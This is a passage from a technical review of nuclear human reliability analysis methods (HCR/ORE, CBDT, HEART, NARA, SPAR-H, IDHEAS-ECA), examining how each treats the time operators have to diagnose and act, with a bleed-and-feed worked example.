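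A defender of HCR/ORE could reply that mistaken crews often recover, because a new alarm sounds, a colleague objects, or the next step of the procedure doesn't make sense. EPRI's documentation notes that some of the measured times may come from crews that made an error or lost time and then recovered, so the curve includes some recovery. In a separate study of 38 simulator cases, with up to 11 crews from each of two plants, the NRC observed operators coping with problems that their procedures did not fully cover by working out what was happening and planning a response. The study used two emergencies, one of which was a loss of heat sink, the type of accident that leads to bleed and feed.

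That is a good reason to expect q to fall as the window gets longer, but not to expect it to follow the lognormal curve. Recovery depends on something contradicting the crew's belief, which more time does not guarantee. In the simulator version of the example, the misleading pump would have kept showing full flow however long the crew watched it.

### EPRI's cause-based trees

To cover long windows, EPRI published a second method alongside the curve, the Cause-Based Decision Tree method (CBDT). The analyst ignores the time available at first and works through eight decision trees, one for each way in which a diagnosis can go wrong. Four concern the information that reaches the crew:

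- the information is not available in the control room;
- it is available, but nobody attends to it;
- somebody misreads it or passes it on wrongly;
- it is misleading.

The other four concern the procedure: the crew skips a step, misinterprets an instruction, misinterprets the logic of a decision, or deliberately departs from the procedure. According to Dawson, analysts rarely use the tree for deliberate violations.

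In the tree for lapses of attention, the analyst judges whether the workload is high, whether the crew must check a reading once or keep monitoring it, whether the display is on a front or a back panel, and whether an alarm marks the critical value. For errors of logic, the questions include whether the step contains the word "not" or mixes "and" with "or". Each path through a tree ends in a probability. The analyst adds up the results of the eight trees, treating their effects as independent, and then reduces the sum if the same operator or a colleague could catch the error. The available time affects this reduction, because a longer window leaves more chances for a second look.

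Under HCR/ORE, the false flow reading would affect the HEP only if it happened to delay the crews that the plant timed. CBDT requires the analyst to ask whether all the cues match the procedure, whether the procedure warns of a difference, and whether the crew has trained for it. The analyst can also use the answers to identify what the plant could fix, which is not possible from a median and a σ alone.

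EPRI adapted the numbers at the ends of the trees from the THERP handbook rather than making new measurements, so for long windows the analyst replaces an extrapolated curve with values that rest largely on expert judgement. This still seems better, because a judgement that a crew has some modest probability of overlooking an unalarmed reading on a back panel may be wrong by a factor of ten, whereas the extrapolated curve can be wrong by a factor of a hundred thousand.

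Dawson calls it good practice to apply both methods and keep the higher reasonable HEP. In the example, the curve would probably give the higher HEP for 10 minutes and the trees for 42. If slowness and misdiagnosis are separate causes of failure, adding the two HEPs, as in the mixture above, would be more logical, but the choice matters little because the higher HEP is always at least half the sum.

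EPRI's definition of CBDT's role creates a more serious problem. EPRI recommends the trees where the curve is too optimistic and also, as the NRC reports, where the curve may give very conservative values. An analyst who is unhappy with an HEP of 0.16 for the 10-minute window could use this advice to replace it with a lower figure from the trees. That figure would barely account for the shortage of time, which is the crew's main problem.

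HCR/ORE remains in use. Kancev and Hausherr (2025) examined how the calculated core damage frequency of the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland depends on whether analysts use THERP or HCR/ORE for the diagnosis part of selected operator actions.

### Measured times for small tasks

For a long time, few programmes followed up the ORE data. An international expert group regretted in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Critical Operator Actions* (1998) that very few simulator programmes still supported HRA. More recent work at Idaho National Laboratory starts from much smaller pieces of behaviour. In *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2024) analysed how long student and professional operators on simplified simulators took to complete "task primitives", the smallest units into which the researchers divide a job, such as checking a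 reading on the control boards or making a decision that the procedure calls for.

The lognormal was not always the best fit. For the task of selecting something on the control boards, Park and colleagues fitted a lognormal to the times of both students and professionals in a procedure for abnormal events. For the same kind of task in one of the emergency procedures, they fitted a Weibull curve to the professionals' times and a normal curve to the students' times after mathematically transforming the data. In a related paper, *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, Yang, Boring and Park tested the times against 13 candidate distributions and also found that several fitted, depending on the task. These results make it harder to treat the lognormal as a law of human response, but they come from short actions on a simple simulator, so they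 do not refute it for a crew's whole diagnosis.

The researchers want these times for simulations in which a virtual operator works through a procedure. The program draws a time for each step from the fitted distribution and adds them up. Over many runs, the share of totals that exceed the available time is the probability of responding too late. The analyst can see which steps take the most time and doesn't have to assume a shape for the distribution of total response times.

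The tail problem remains because, even if a computer runs a million virtual crews, the slowest ones come from distributions that researchers fitted to a small number of real people. If the program draws each step independently, it may also make crews too much alike, because slow and fast steps cancel out. With 50 similar steps, each with a standard deviation of half its mean, the total time would have a standard deviation of only about 7% of its mean. Real crews in the ORE data varied far more, presumably because a crew that is slow at one step tends to be slow at the next. Also, a virtual operator settles on the wrong diagnosis only if the model includes that possibility.

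## Shortage of time as an error multiplier in HEART

In the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), the analyst multiplies a base error probability by a factor for each adverse condition, such as shortage of time. The method doesn't require a time curve or measured response times. Jerry Williams outlined it in 1985 while working for Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board. He wanted a quick method that would suit any industry and help engineers reduce errors as well as predict them. Analysts have since used it in nuclear power, rail, aviation, offshore engineering and hospitals, for example to study data entry errors in radiotherapy.

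### How the calculation works

HEART has nine generic task types, each with a nominal HEP for perfect conditions. It also has 38 error-producing conditions, its name for performance shaping factors, each with a maximum multiplier. In the original list, these multipliers run from 17 for an unfamiliar situation down to 1.02 for age. The second highest is 11, for what Williams called "a shortage of time available for error detection and correction".

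A condition rarely applies in full, so the analyst gives each one an "assessed proportion of affect" (HEART's own spelling) between 0 and 1. The calculation is then:

factor for one condition = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

HEP = nominal HEP × the factors for all the conditions that apply

A proportion of 0 gives a factor of 1 and leaves the HEP unchanged, while a proportion of 1 gives the full multiplier. Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, written for Britain's workplace safety regulator, work through a case with three conditions. The task is to restore a system to its original state, or shift it to a new one, by following procedures with some checking. Its nominal HEP is 0.003. Inexperience has a maximum of 3 and a proportion of 0.4, which gives a factor of 1.8. The need to apply a technique opposite to the usual one has a proportion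 of 1 and gives a factor of 6, and a misperception of the risk gives 3.4. Multiplying the nominal HEP by these three factors gives 0.11. Adding a shortage of time with a proportion of 0.5 would raise the HEP to 0.66. With a proportion of 1, the HEP would be 1.21, and the analyst would have to cap it at 1.

The same task type is a reasonable choice for bleed and feed, which crews also carry out by procedure. With time as the only adverse condition, the results are:

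| Proportion for shortage of time | Factor | HEP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.033 |

Even a proportion of 0.1 doubles the HEP, so an analyst who includes a condition just to be safe substantially changes the estimate.

### What a proportion of 0.5 means

Descriptions of HEART differ on what the proportion measures. In Bell and Holroyd's account, it is how strongly the condition affects the task, so 0.5 would mean that time is moderately short. In a 2023 review for the NRC, *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues interpret it as the likelihood that the condition exists at all, so 0.5 means that time is equally likely to be very short or plentiful.

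The formula suits the second reading better. If p is the probability that the full multiplier of 11 applies, and the HEP otherwise stays at its nominal value, the average multiplier is 11p + (1 − p), or 10p + 1, which is exactly HEART's factor. On the first reading, the formula makes the HEP rise in a straight line from no shortage of time to the worst shortage. There is no particular reason why it should, and the curves in the previous sections are not straight.

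The reading also affects how conditions combine. Suppose time shortage and high emotional stress each have a probability of 0.5, with multipliers of 11 and 2. HEART multiplies the two averages, 6 and 1.5, to get 9, which is correct if the conditions occur independently. If they always occur together, the multiplier is 22 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 11.5. In this example, HEART would then modestly underestimate the probability of error.

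### The example without a clock

The formula does not include the available time in minutes, so the windows of 13 and 45 minutes give different HEPs only if the analyst assigns them different proportions. An analyst might choose 0.8 for the short window and 0 for the long one, which gives 0.027 and 0.003. A colleague applying the method just as correctly might choose 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 0.012 and 0.006.

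The condition refers to the time for detecting and correcting errors, which gives some guidance. The median crew in the example diagnoses the event in 5 minutes and acts in 3, so it has 5 minutes left in the short window, and 37 in the long one, to notice, say, that only one of the two relief valves has opened. But a crew that needs 10 minutes for the diagnosis has no time left in the short window. An analyst who pictures the median crew will choose a lower proportion than one who pictures the slow crew, although the HEP is supposed to cover both crews.

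Whatever the analyst decides, time alone can't make the HEP for one window more than 11 times the HEP for the other. The ratio was roughly 300 on the THERP curve. HEART's highest value for the short window is 0.033, a third of THERP's median of 0.1. Its lowest value for the long window is 0.003, ten times THERP's.

HEART may well be more accurate for the long window. Extra time cannot lower its estimate below the nominal HEP, much as extra time does not help crews that settle on a wrong diagnosis and never correct it. For a crew with 42 minutes to think, an HEP of 0.003 is more plausible than the lognormal curve's 0.00000005.

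HEART does worse when the window is very short. If the window shrank to two minutes, no crew could finish an action that takes three minutes, yet the time condition would still give an HEP of at most 0.033. The analyst has to notice this separately and set the HEP to 1. Several of the eight HRA developers and researchers interviewed by Baweja and colleagues said that a lack of time can overwhelm every other factor because it practically guarantees failure. They still didn't think that time needed different mathematics from the other factors.

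Making a multiplier depend on time is easy, but justifying the dependence is harder. El-Shanawany, in *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, uses a factor that falls exponentially as the time available grows beyond a baseline. His example is a gas-cooled reactor in which some control rods have failed to insert and operators must inject nitrogen to keep the reactor shut down. The usual pessimistic assumption is that they have 3 hours, for which his illustration uses an HEP of 0.001. When he instead spreads the available time over 3 to 24 hours, with half the probability between 12 and 18, the average HEP falls to 0.00065. This moves the operator action from the largest contributor to system failure to the second largest, behind a valve that fails to open.

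El-Shanawany says that this time factor has no basis in human reliability research and that he chose it for simplicity. His numbers imply a time scale of 24 hours. With that scale, the difference between 13 and 45 minutes would change an HEP by about 2%, so an analyst would need a different time scale for bleed and feed and would have to find a source for it. HEART instead asks the analyst for a proportion, which is also made up but is visibly a judgement.

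### Where the 11 comes from

Williams derived the conditions from published experiments. A developer whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed about HEART recalled a review of work on response time, learning and memory, and said that sorting the papers revealed common causes of failure. Williams wrote the detailed user manual in 1992 for the power company Nuclear Electric. Bell and Holroyd report that Nuclear Electric's successor, British Energy, supplied copies only on request and with restrictions. This makes it difficult for an outsider to trace a multiplier such as 11 back to particular experiments.

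Three decades after HEART appeared, Williams and a colleague at Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory checked its conditions against newer research. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) describes their search of some 25,000 papers and internet sources. They kept studies that had at least 10 participants per condition, used people representative of the working population, and reported usable data on errors. Only 180 papers met these criteria, an average of fewer than five for each of the 38 conditions, and about 15 of the 180 concerned age alone.

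The criteria excluded studies that measured only reaction time, because turning reaction times into error rates requires further assumptions. That is sensible for a method that predicts errors, but it means that the simulator response times behind HCR/ORE, probably the most direct evidence on how long reactor crews take to respond, could not count for or against the time condition.

Bell and Williams concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions and their multipliers were fit for purpose. A condition could pass either because new evidence supported it or because no new evidence contradicted it. For example, "a conflict of short term and long term objectives" passed, although Bell and Williams acknowledge that nobody has researched it systematically.

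Time shortage is among the 32, so its multiplier stays at 11. Bell and Williams do not say which of the two ways it passed. They write that quantitative research indicates errors increase about 11 times under time pressure, against about 1.4 times for boredom. However, they cite no study for either figure in their conference paper and leave the detailed evidence to a longer journal article.

The boredom figure of 1.4 equals HEART's original multiplier for a task with little or no intrinsic meaning. Shortly after giving this figure, Bell and Williams say that the same condition needs research because there isn't enough quantitative information about it. The 1.4 therefore looks like the old value restated, and the 11 beside it may be too, so the sentence provides very little support for the time multiplier.

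The six conditions that they revised show more clearly how a multiplier comes about:

| Condition | Original | Revised | Evidence that Bell and Williams cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 | studies from 1.02 to 2.2 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 | one study at 2.2, few others |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 | 1.4 and 1.9 in one study of cold |
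| Unneeded extra team member | 1.03 | 1.2 | one new study, at 1.29 |
| Lost sleep, per 24 hours | 1.1 | 1.2 | about 20% less reliable |
| Age, per ten years | 1.02 | 1.16 | 15 to 20% less reliable |

For each condition, Bell and Williams looked at how the data clustered, set aside apparent outliers and estimated a worst case. The results don't follow one rule. The multiplier for inconsistent displays is higher than the one figure they quote, while the multiplier for an extra team member is lower than the only new measurement, which came from people taking a driving test with or without another candidate present. All six changes raised the multipliers of conditions near the bottom of the list. The review changed none of the conditions that have the greatest effect on an HEP.

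They also added distraction, with a multiplier of 4, and time of day, with a multiplier of 2.4 between the best hour, in the afternoon, and the worst, in the small hours. In the evidence, the multiplier for distraction ranged from 2 to 4, and they used the top of the range. They were a little surprised that it was so low, since one might expect a major disruption to increase errors by several orders of magnitude. Intuition about the size of such effects can therefore be far off, though this doesn't show that the multiplier of 11 for shortage of time is too high.

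The review was not independent either. Williams created HEART, and his company and the Health and Safety Executive jointly paid for the work. But the reviewers published their selection criteria and admitted gaps in the evidence, and few other HRA methods have had their numbers checked against the literature on this scale.

### A worst case without a worst deadline

A maximum multiplier makes sense for a condition with a natural limit, but shortage of time has no limit short of certain failure. If the deadline is tight enough, everyone fails, which for a task with a nominal HEP of 0.003 means a multiplier of 333. The figure of 11 must therefore describe a lesser shortage, but the definition does not say how much less. An analyst who assigns a proportion of 0.5 is rating the shortage as half of an undefined maximum.

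The ratio also depends on how often people fail when they have plenty of time. If participants make errors in 10% of trials without time pressure, their error rate can't rise more than tenfold. The increase could be much larger for a task with a baseline of 0.3%, but measuring that baseline would take thousands of trials. The usable experiments will therefore mostly involve fairly error-prone tasks, and applying their ratios to skilled plant operators is itself an assumption.

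The same factor also seems unlikely to suit everyone. Gideon and Boring (2024), in *Experience-Performance Impact Curve (EPIC)*, argue that experience significantly moderates the effect of time pressure on decisions, and that traditional methods often neglect this. HEART has conditions for inexperience and unfamiliarity, but because it multiplies the factors, the same shortage of time raises the HEP by the same ratio for a novice and a veteran.

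### Counting the same shortage twice

Bell and Holroyd warn of double counting, because the descriptions of the task types already imply some conditions. Three of Williams's nine task types, for example, mention speed. One is a fairly simple task performed rapidly or given scant attention, with a nominal HEP of 0.09. An analyst who chooses it because the crew is in a hurry, and then applies the full multiplier for time, gets 0.99, which means almost certain failure.

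The choice of task type can also change the HEP more than shortage of time can. If an analyst treats bleed and feed as a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill, the nominal HEP is 0.16, which is 53 times the value for following a procedure (0.003). HEART also gives little guidance on how finely to divide a task. An analyst who quantifies diagnosis and execution as two tasks, each at 0.018, gets about twice the HEP of one who treats them as a single task.

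Conditions can also overlap with each other. A crew with 13 minutes to save the core is short of time, under stress and in a situation it has met only in training. If the analyst assigns a proportion of 0.5 to time, 0.2 to unfamiliarity and 0.5 to stress, with the revised stress multiplier of 2, the factors are 6, 4.2 and 1.5, and their product raises the HEP from 0.003 to 0.11. Adding the effects instead would give a total factor of 1 + 5 + 3.2 + 0.5 = 9.7 and an HEP of 0.029. Multiplying therefore gives an HEP nearly four times as high, a bigger difference than most disagreements about the proportion for time would make.

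The evidence does not favour HEART's choice to multiply the factors. Baweja and colleagues reviewed experiments that combined stressors such as heat and noise, and found that the effects were mostly additive, with very few signs of larger combined effects. Most of these studies combined only two factors, so they don't show how five or six would interact. But the developer interviewed about HEART also defended treating conditions as independent by saying there is no evidence that their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. This is an argument against the formula, since multiplying factors greater than 1 always gives more than adding their effects.

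The same developer also defended multiplication on more practical grounds, because it is simple and intuitive and people found a percentage-based alternative hard to understand. The developer argued that a product above 1 means the task has a serious problem that needs fixing, and that identifying the most influential conditions matters more than the precision of the number. Bell and Williams likewise think that any remaining doubts are about the size of the effects, not whether the conditions matter or how they rank.

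This answer is good for an engineer who wants to know what to improve. If time shortage contributes a factor of 6 and stress a factor of 1.5, it makes sense to look for extra minutes before trying to calm the crew, and that advice would still hold if either factor were badly wrong. The answer is weaker for a PRA, where the size of the HEP matters. Developers whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed replied that many human errors contribute little to the total risk and that a PRA carries the uncertainty through to its result, but neither reply helps with an action as critical as bleed and feed.

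### NARA, the nuclear successor

British Energy sponsored a nuclear version of HEART, the Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA), which a group led by Barry Kirwan described in 2005. NARA keeps HEART's formula and assessed proportion but changes many of their inputs. It has 18 error-producing conditions and 14 task types, which the developers compared with a database of recorded human error probabilities. According to the developer interviewed about NARA, some 30 British assessors agreed that the HEART conditions it left out were of academic interest only.

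Time pressure was among the factors kept. The same developer named it as one of the three big factors, along with unfamiliar situations and misleading interfaces. The developer thought that time pressure overlaps with stress because both use up mental capacity, and that good teamwork can compensate for either. NARA's formula leaves out such interactions. Its developers looked for them in limited data and in sessions with experts, but found no robust pattern. They kept multiplication partly because it was traditional and gave pessimistic results, and partly because some of their data showed combined effects larger than the sum, which contradicts what the HEART developer said.

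Bell and Holroyd report that NARA's developers raised or lowered some of HEART's maximum multipliers and left others unchanged. The method is proprietary, and their review does not list the new values. They also mention that NARA adds more guidance on choosing the proportion and a separate approach to events that unfold over a long time. The separate approach fills a gap in HEART, whose time condition can only raise an HEP, so a crew with ten hours gets the same nominal value as a crew with one hour.

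The developers tried for a couple of years to build conditions that improve performance in general into NARA, but found no consistent benefit. They called this the "John Wayne effect" because a crew may well include someone who rescues the situation, but an assessor can't assume that person will be on shift.

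## Available time in SPAR-H

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis) also multiplies a base probability by factors, but it gives time much more weight than HEART does. Plentiful time can divide the HEP by 100, whereas in HEART it does not lower the HEP. Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H for the NRC, and the first version, from 1995, was used in a programme that assesses how close operating events came to an accident. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) is the standard description.

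The analyst splits a failure event into diagnosis, with a base HEP of 0.01, and action, with a base HEP of 0.001. Diagnosis covers all the mental work, down to simply deciding to act, so nearly every event has both parts. The analyst rates eight performance shaping factors for each part, multiplies the base HEP by the results, and adds the two HEPs. These are the largest and smallest multipliers:

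| Factor | Worst, diagnosis | Worst, action | Best, diagnosis | Best, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Complexity | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Experience and training | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Procedures | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Displays and controls | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Work processes | 2 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

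The analyst sets the human error probability (HEP) to 1.0 if the time is inadequate or the operator is unfit to act. If the time is adequate but short, bad procedures or displays can raise the HEP more than the shortage of time can. Extra time can lower the HEP far more than any other factor can.

Multiplying several large factors can push the result above 1. When three or more factors are adverse, the analyst therefore uses a correction, in which F is the product of all eight multipliers:

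HEP = base HEP × F / [base HEP × (F − 1) + 1]

This is the same as multiplying the odds of failure by F. A base HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. With barely adequate time, extreme stress and high complexity, F is 10 × 5 × 5 = 250. The odds become 250 to 99, which is an HEP of 0.72. Multiplying the base HEP by F would have given 2.5, which is not a valid probability.

The correction applies only when at least three factors are adverse. If time is barely adequate (×10) and displays are misleading (×50), multiplying the nominal HEP by both factors gives 5, which the analyst has to cap at 1. If the crew is also under high stress (×2), the correction applies and the HEP falls to 0.91, so the rule, taken literally, makes a stressed crew slightly more reliable than a calm one.

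### The time levels

The levels compare the time a crew has for each part of the task with the time it needs.

| Level | Time for diagnosis | Time for action | Multiplier | Diagnosis HEP | Action HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Too short to diagnose the problem | Less than required | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Barely adequate | About two thirds of the average time required | About equal to the time required | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
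| Nominal | Enough on average | Somewhat more than required | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Extra | One to two times nominal, and over 30 minutes | At least 5 times the time required | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Expansive | More than twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | At least 50 times the time required | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

SPAR-H also has a level for insufficient information, with a multiplier of 1. An analyst who knows nothing about the timing therefore gets the same HEP as one who has established that the time is nominal.

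In the bleed-and-feed example, the nominal diagnosis time is 5 minutes. The short window leaves 10 minutes for diagnosis, which is twice the nominal time but under the 30-minute minimum for any credit, so the diagnosis HEP stays at 0.01. The long window leaves 42 minutes, or 8.4 times the nominal time, and the diagnosis HEP falls to 0.0001. Adding the nominal action HEP of 0.001 gives totals of 0.011 and 0.0011.

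The result for the long window depends on how the analyst reads the definition of expansive time. The 2005 wording also describes the time as "inordinate", with "a day or more" in brackets. An analyst who follows this wording would not call 42 minutes expansive and would probably choose extra time, which gives 0.001. But 8.4 times the nominal time doesn't fit the definition of extra time either.

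### Small disagreements about minutes

Suppose a second analyst takes 15 minutes as the nominal diagnosis time, perhaps because she includes working through the procedure and getting the supervisor's agreement. The short window of 10 minutes is then two thirds of the nominal time, which is barely adequate, and its HEP rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The HEP for the long window stays at 0.0001, since 42 minutes is still more than twice the nominal time.

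The two analysts could get this result with estimates one minute apart instead of ten. SPAR-H has no level between two thirds of the nominal time and the full nominal time, so the analyst has to round up or down. If one analyst estimates 12 minutes and another 13, the first may round to nominal and the second to barely adequate, which changes the HEP tenfold.

The step at 30 minutes is even larger. For a task with a nominal time of 5 minutes, the HEP drops two levels at once because 31 minutes is more than twice the nominal time. The table compares SPAR-H with the HCR/ORE curve for the same median of 5 minutes, using the average spread for a plain alarm (σ = 0.57).

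| Minutes for diagnosis | SPAR-H | HCR/ORE |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 29 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| 42 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |

The two methods agree at 42 minutes, but this looks like a coincidence, because SPAR-H would give the same value at 31 or 300 minutes.

The first two rows show a more basic problem. If the median response time is 5 minutes and crews have exactly 5 minutes, half of them will be late, whatever the shape of the curve. Yet SPAR-H defines nominal time as enough "on average" and permits an HEP of 0.01 for it. This makes sense only if nominal time is comfortably longer than the median, so an analyst who has timed crews in a simulator needs to add a margin to the median before using it as nominal time.

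*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), written for the NRC's risk analysts, partly addresses this. It suggests estimating the time a better-than-average operator needs and adding a small but significant allowance. It also warns against overly precise estimates that lead to "threshold effects", and says that 25 to 30 minutes for diagnosis should count as nominal even if it is twice the nominal time. This settles how to treat times just below the threshold, but the drop just above it remains.

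Their other remedy is to define the levels by the time margin, which is the time available minus the time required. Time is inadequate if the margin is negative, barely adequate if it is zero, nominal if it is slightly above zero, extra if it is less than the time required, and expansive if it is more than the time required. Whaley and colleagues hope this will reduce over-literal reliance on the 30-minute criterion. For short windows, however, that criterion is a useful safeguard. In the example, a crew with 10 minutes for a 5-minute diagnosis has a margin of 5 minutes, which is on the border between extra and expansive. Without the 30-minute minimum, the HEP would fall from 0.01 to 0.001 or even 0.0001, although according to the response-time curve, about one crew in nine would still be working on the diagnosis when the 10 minutes ran out.

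### Where the multipliers came from

Boring and Blackman (2007) published *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* because the method's own documents did not clearly explain how the multipliers were derived. They match the time levels to a single table of THERP's screening values, which from 20 minutes onwards are ten times the nominal values.

| Time for diagnosis in THERP | Screening HEP | SPAR-H level |
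|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 | Inadequate |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | none |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | Barely adequate |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | Nominal |
| 60 minutes | 0.001 | Extra |
| One day | 0.0001 | Expansive |

The base HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis is THERP's screening value for 30 minutes. Boring and Blackman connect the choice with the "30-minute rule", a general guideline for how long operators should have before they must act. The base HEP for action comes from the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for operating the wrong switch and from several simple tasks in THERP, such as following one step of a short written procedure.

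The ratios in SPAR-H's definitions fit this table well for a task with a nominal time of 30 minutes. Twenty minutes is two thirds of that time and 60 minutes is twice it, so SPAR-H reproduces THERP's screening values at 20, 30 and 60 minutes. For faster tasks, SPAR-H gives lower values than the table. With a nominal time of 5 minutes, it gives 0.01 for a 10-minute diagnosis, where the table has 0.5. At 42 minutes, interpolating between the table's rows gives about 0.003, some 30 times SPAR-H's value.

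Scaling time to the task is an extra assumption that THERP can't justify, because its experts made their judgements about minutes after an alarm, not multiples of a nominal time. The assumption is still reasonable, and HCR also scaled time, dividing it by the median. The expansive level has a further problem, because THERP gives its HEP for a full day, while the SPAR-H level begins just above twice the nominal time.

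The case for the action multipliers is weaker, because Boring and Blackman list no separate THERP values for the time available to carry out an action. SPAR-H uses the same multipliers for action as for diagnosis, so a judgement about how long it takes to understand an alarm also determines the credit for having plenty of time to turn a valve.

The credit for ample time was also a later addition to the method. In the 1995 version, time formed a single factor with stress, complexity and workload. Under low stress, the multiplier was 1 whether time was adequate or expansive. Under high stress, it was 5 with adequate time and 2 with expansive time. After the 1999 revision split this factor into three, the diagnosis HEP for a crew under low stress with more than enough time fell from 0.01 to as little as 0.0001. Boring and Blackman mention no new measurements to support this change.

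The 1995 version had a few levels with multipliers below 1, and the 1999 revision added several more, including the credits for time. Boring and Blackman say that these new multipliers rest on expert judgement without a direct link to THERP or to data, and that they are conservative and have a negligible effect on the HEP. Neither claim fits the time factor well, because their own table links its two credit levels to THERP, and the credit for time can reduce the HEP a hundredfold.

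### Dividing the window between diagnosis and action

Diagnosis and action share one time window, so the analyst must decide which gets the spare minutes. Whaley and colleagues advise first giving the action its nominal time, meaning the minimum plus some allowance, and leaving the rest for diagnosis. In the example, the action takes 3 minutes. Allowing one extra minute leaves 9 minutes for diagnosis in the short window and 41 in the long one, and the HEPs do not change.

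In the long window, the total HEP depends heavily on which part gets its time first. If an analyst gave diagnosis its 5 minutes first, 40 minutes would remain for a 3-minute action. The diagnosis HEP would be 0.01 and the action HEP 0.0001, for a total of 0.0101, about nine times the 0.0011 under the recommended rule. If the analyst compared the whole 45 minutes with each part separately, the total would be only 0.0002, because the analyst would count the same spare minutes twice.

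The recommended order seems sensible because a crew that understands the situation early can usually act early, and spare time is more useful for noticing a wrong diagnosis than for turning a switch. It also gives the largest reduction possible within the time window without double counting, because all the credit for spare time goes to the larger of the two base HEPs.

Whaley and colleagues add that if the analyst divides the window without specifically estimating how long the diagnosis takes, the time for diagnosis can be rated only nominal or barely adequate. Without an estimate like the 5 minutes in the example, the long window's diagnosis HEP would be 0.01 or higher. The estimate has to include the time for reading the instruments, gathering information, talking within the crew and getting any permission the crew needs, because the decision itself may take only a moment.

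They also tell analysts to count each problem once. If the crew's main difficulty is having only five minutes to act, the time factor should reflect this and the complexity factor should stay nominal. One factor may still raise the error estimate while another lowers it, as when a complex task comes with plenty of time. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2012), a shorter conference version, advises rating the factors separately for diagnosis and action, because a situation that is hard to understand may call for a simple response.

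Offsetting factors in this way can produce a wrong estimate when extra time does not remove the difficulty. If the analyst rates the displays as misleading because of the false flow reading in the simulator, the multiplier of 50 raises the diagnosis HEP to 0.5 in the short window and to 0.005 in the long one. The second figure is based on the assumption that the longer window makes a deceived crew 100 times less likely to fail, but the calculation does not include whether the crew has any reason to doubt the reading.

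### Time, stress and the petroleum adaptation

The factors also overlap in practice. *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors* (Laumann and Rasmussen, 2014) cites a study by Boring of how analysts rated the factors. The ratings for available time and stress correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action, so they shared about 45% and 25% of their variation.

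Laumann and Rasmussen suspect that overlapping definitions are part of the cause. One SPAR-H document includes a crew's feeling of being rushed under available time, while another, by Whaley and colleagues, puts it under stress, so an analyst could easily count it twice. Barely adequate time and high stress together give a diagnosis HEP of 0.2, twice the value for barely adequate time alone.

The correlation doesn't prove that analysts count anything twice, because short deadlines cause stress, and the two ratings would rise and fall together even if analysts judged each condition separately. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing why analysts chose each level, or comparing their HEPs with failure rates for crews that were short of time but calm. The 1995 version avoided part of the problem by using one multiplier for the combination. It gave a stressful and complex event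 with adequate time a factor of 5, whereas the same event can now get 5 for stress and another 5 for complexity.

Laumann and Rasmussen were working towards Petro-HRA, an adaptation of SPAR-H for the petroleum industry. They drew on the research literature, existing analyses, and interviews with consultants who had used SPAR-H in that industry. Their proposal, which they presented as work in progress, puts time pressure under available time and changes the levels:

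| Proposed level | Multiplier | HEP from a base of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough time | none | 1.0 |
| Extreme time pressure, barely enough time | 50 | 0.5 |
| High or moderate time pressure | 10 | 0.1 |
| Time neither helps nor harms performance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Extra time | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The new multiplier of 50 fills the gap between an HEP of 0.1 and certain failure. It corresponds to THERP's screening value of 0.5 at 10 minutes, which SPAR-H's developers had skipped. Laumann and Rasmussen found no explanation for this. They also drop the multiplier of 0.01, which they consider very optimistic. In the example, the diagnosis HEP for the long window would then be 0.001 instead of 0.0001.

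Both changes look like improvements. The upper levels come closer to what response-time curves predict for crews with barely enough time, and the lower limit leaves more room for a lasting misdiagnosis. However, Laumann and Rasmussen had not yet defined the levels in minutes. Until someone does, one analyst may rate the time pressure as extreme and another as high, and their HEPs will differ fivefold. Laumann and Rasmussen also point out that SPAR-H gives analysts very little help in estimating how long a task takes. They want guidance that covers distractions, the time for reading procedures, and the difference between fast, aggressive crews and slow, methodical ones.

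### The NRC's newer method

In 2007 Boring and Blackman described SPAR-H as widely used by industry and regulators, and the 2011 guidance was meant for NRC staff who assess events at particular plants. The NRC has since developed IDHEAS-ECA (ECA stands for "event and condition assessment"), first released in 2020, for the same kind of work. It replaces SPAR-H's time levels with the calculated probability that the time required exceeds the time available, which removes the jump at 30 minutes. HEPs from the two methods are not interchangeable, so anyone comparing an older NRC assessment with a newer one needs to check which method each used before attributing a change in the HEP to a change at the plant.

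## Feeling rushed and being short of time

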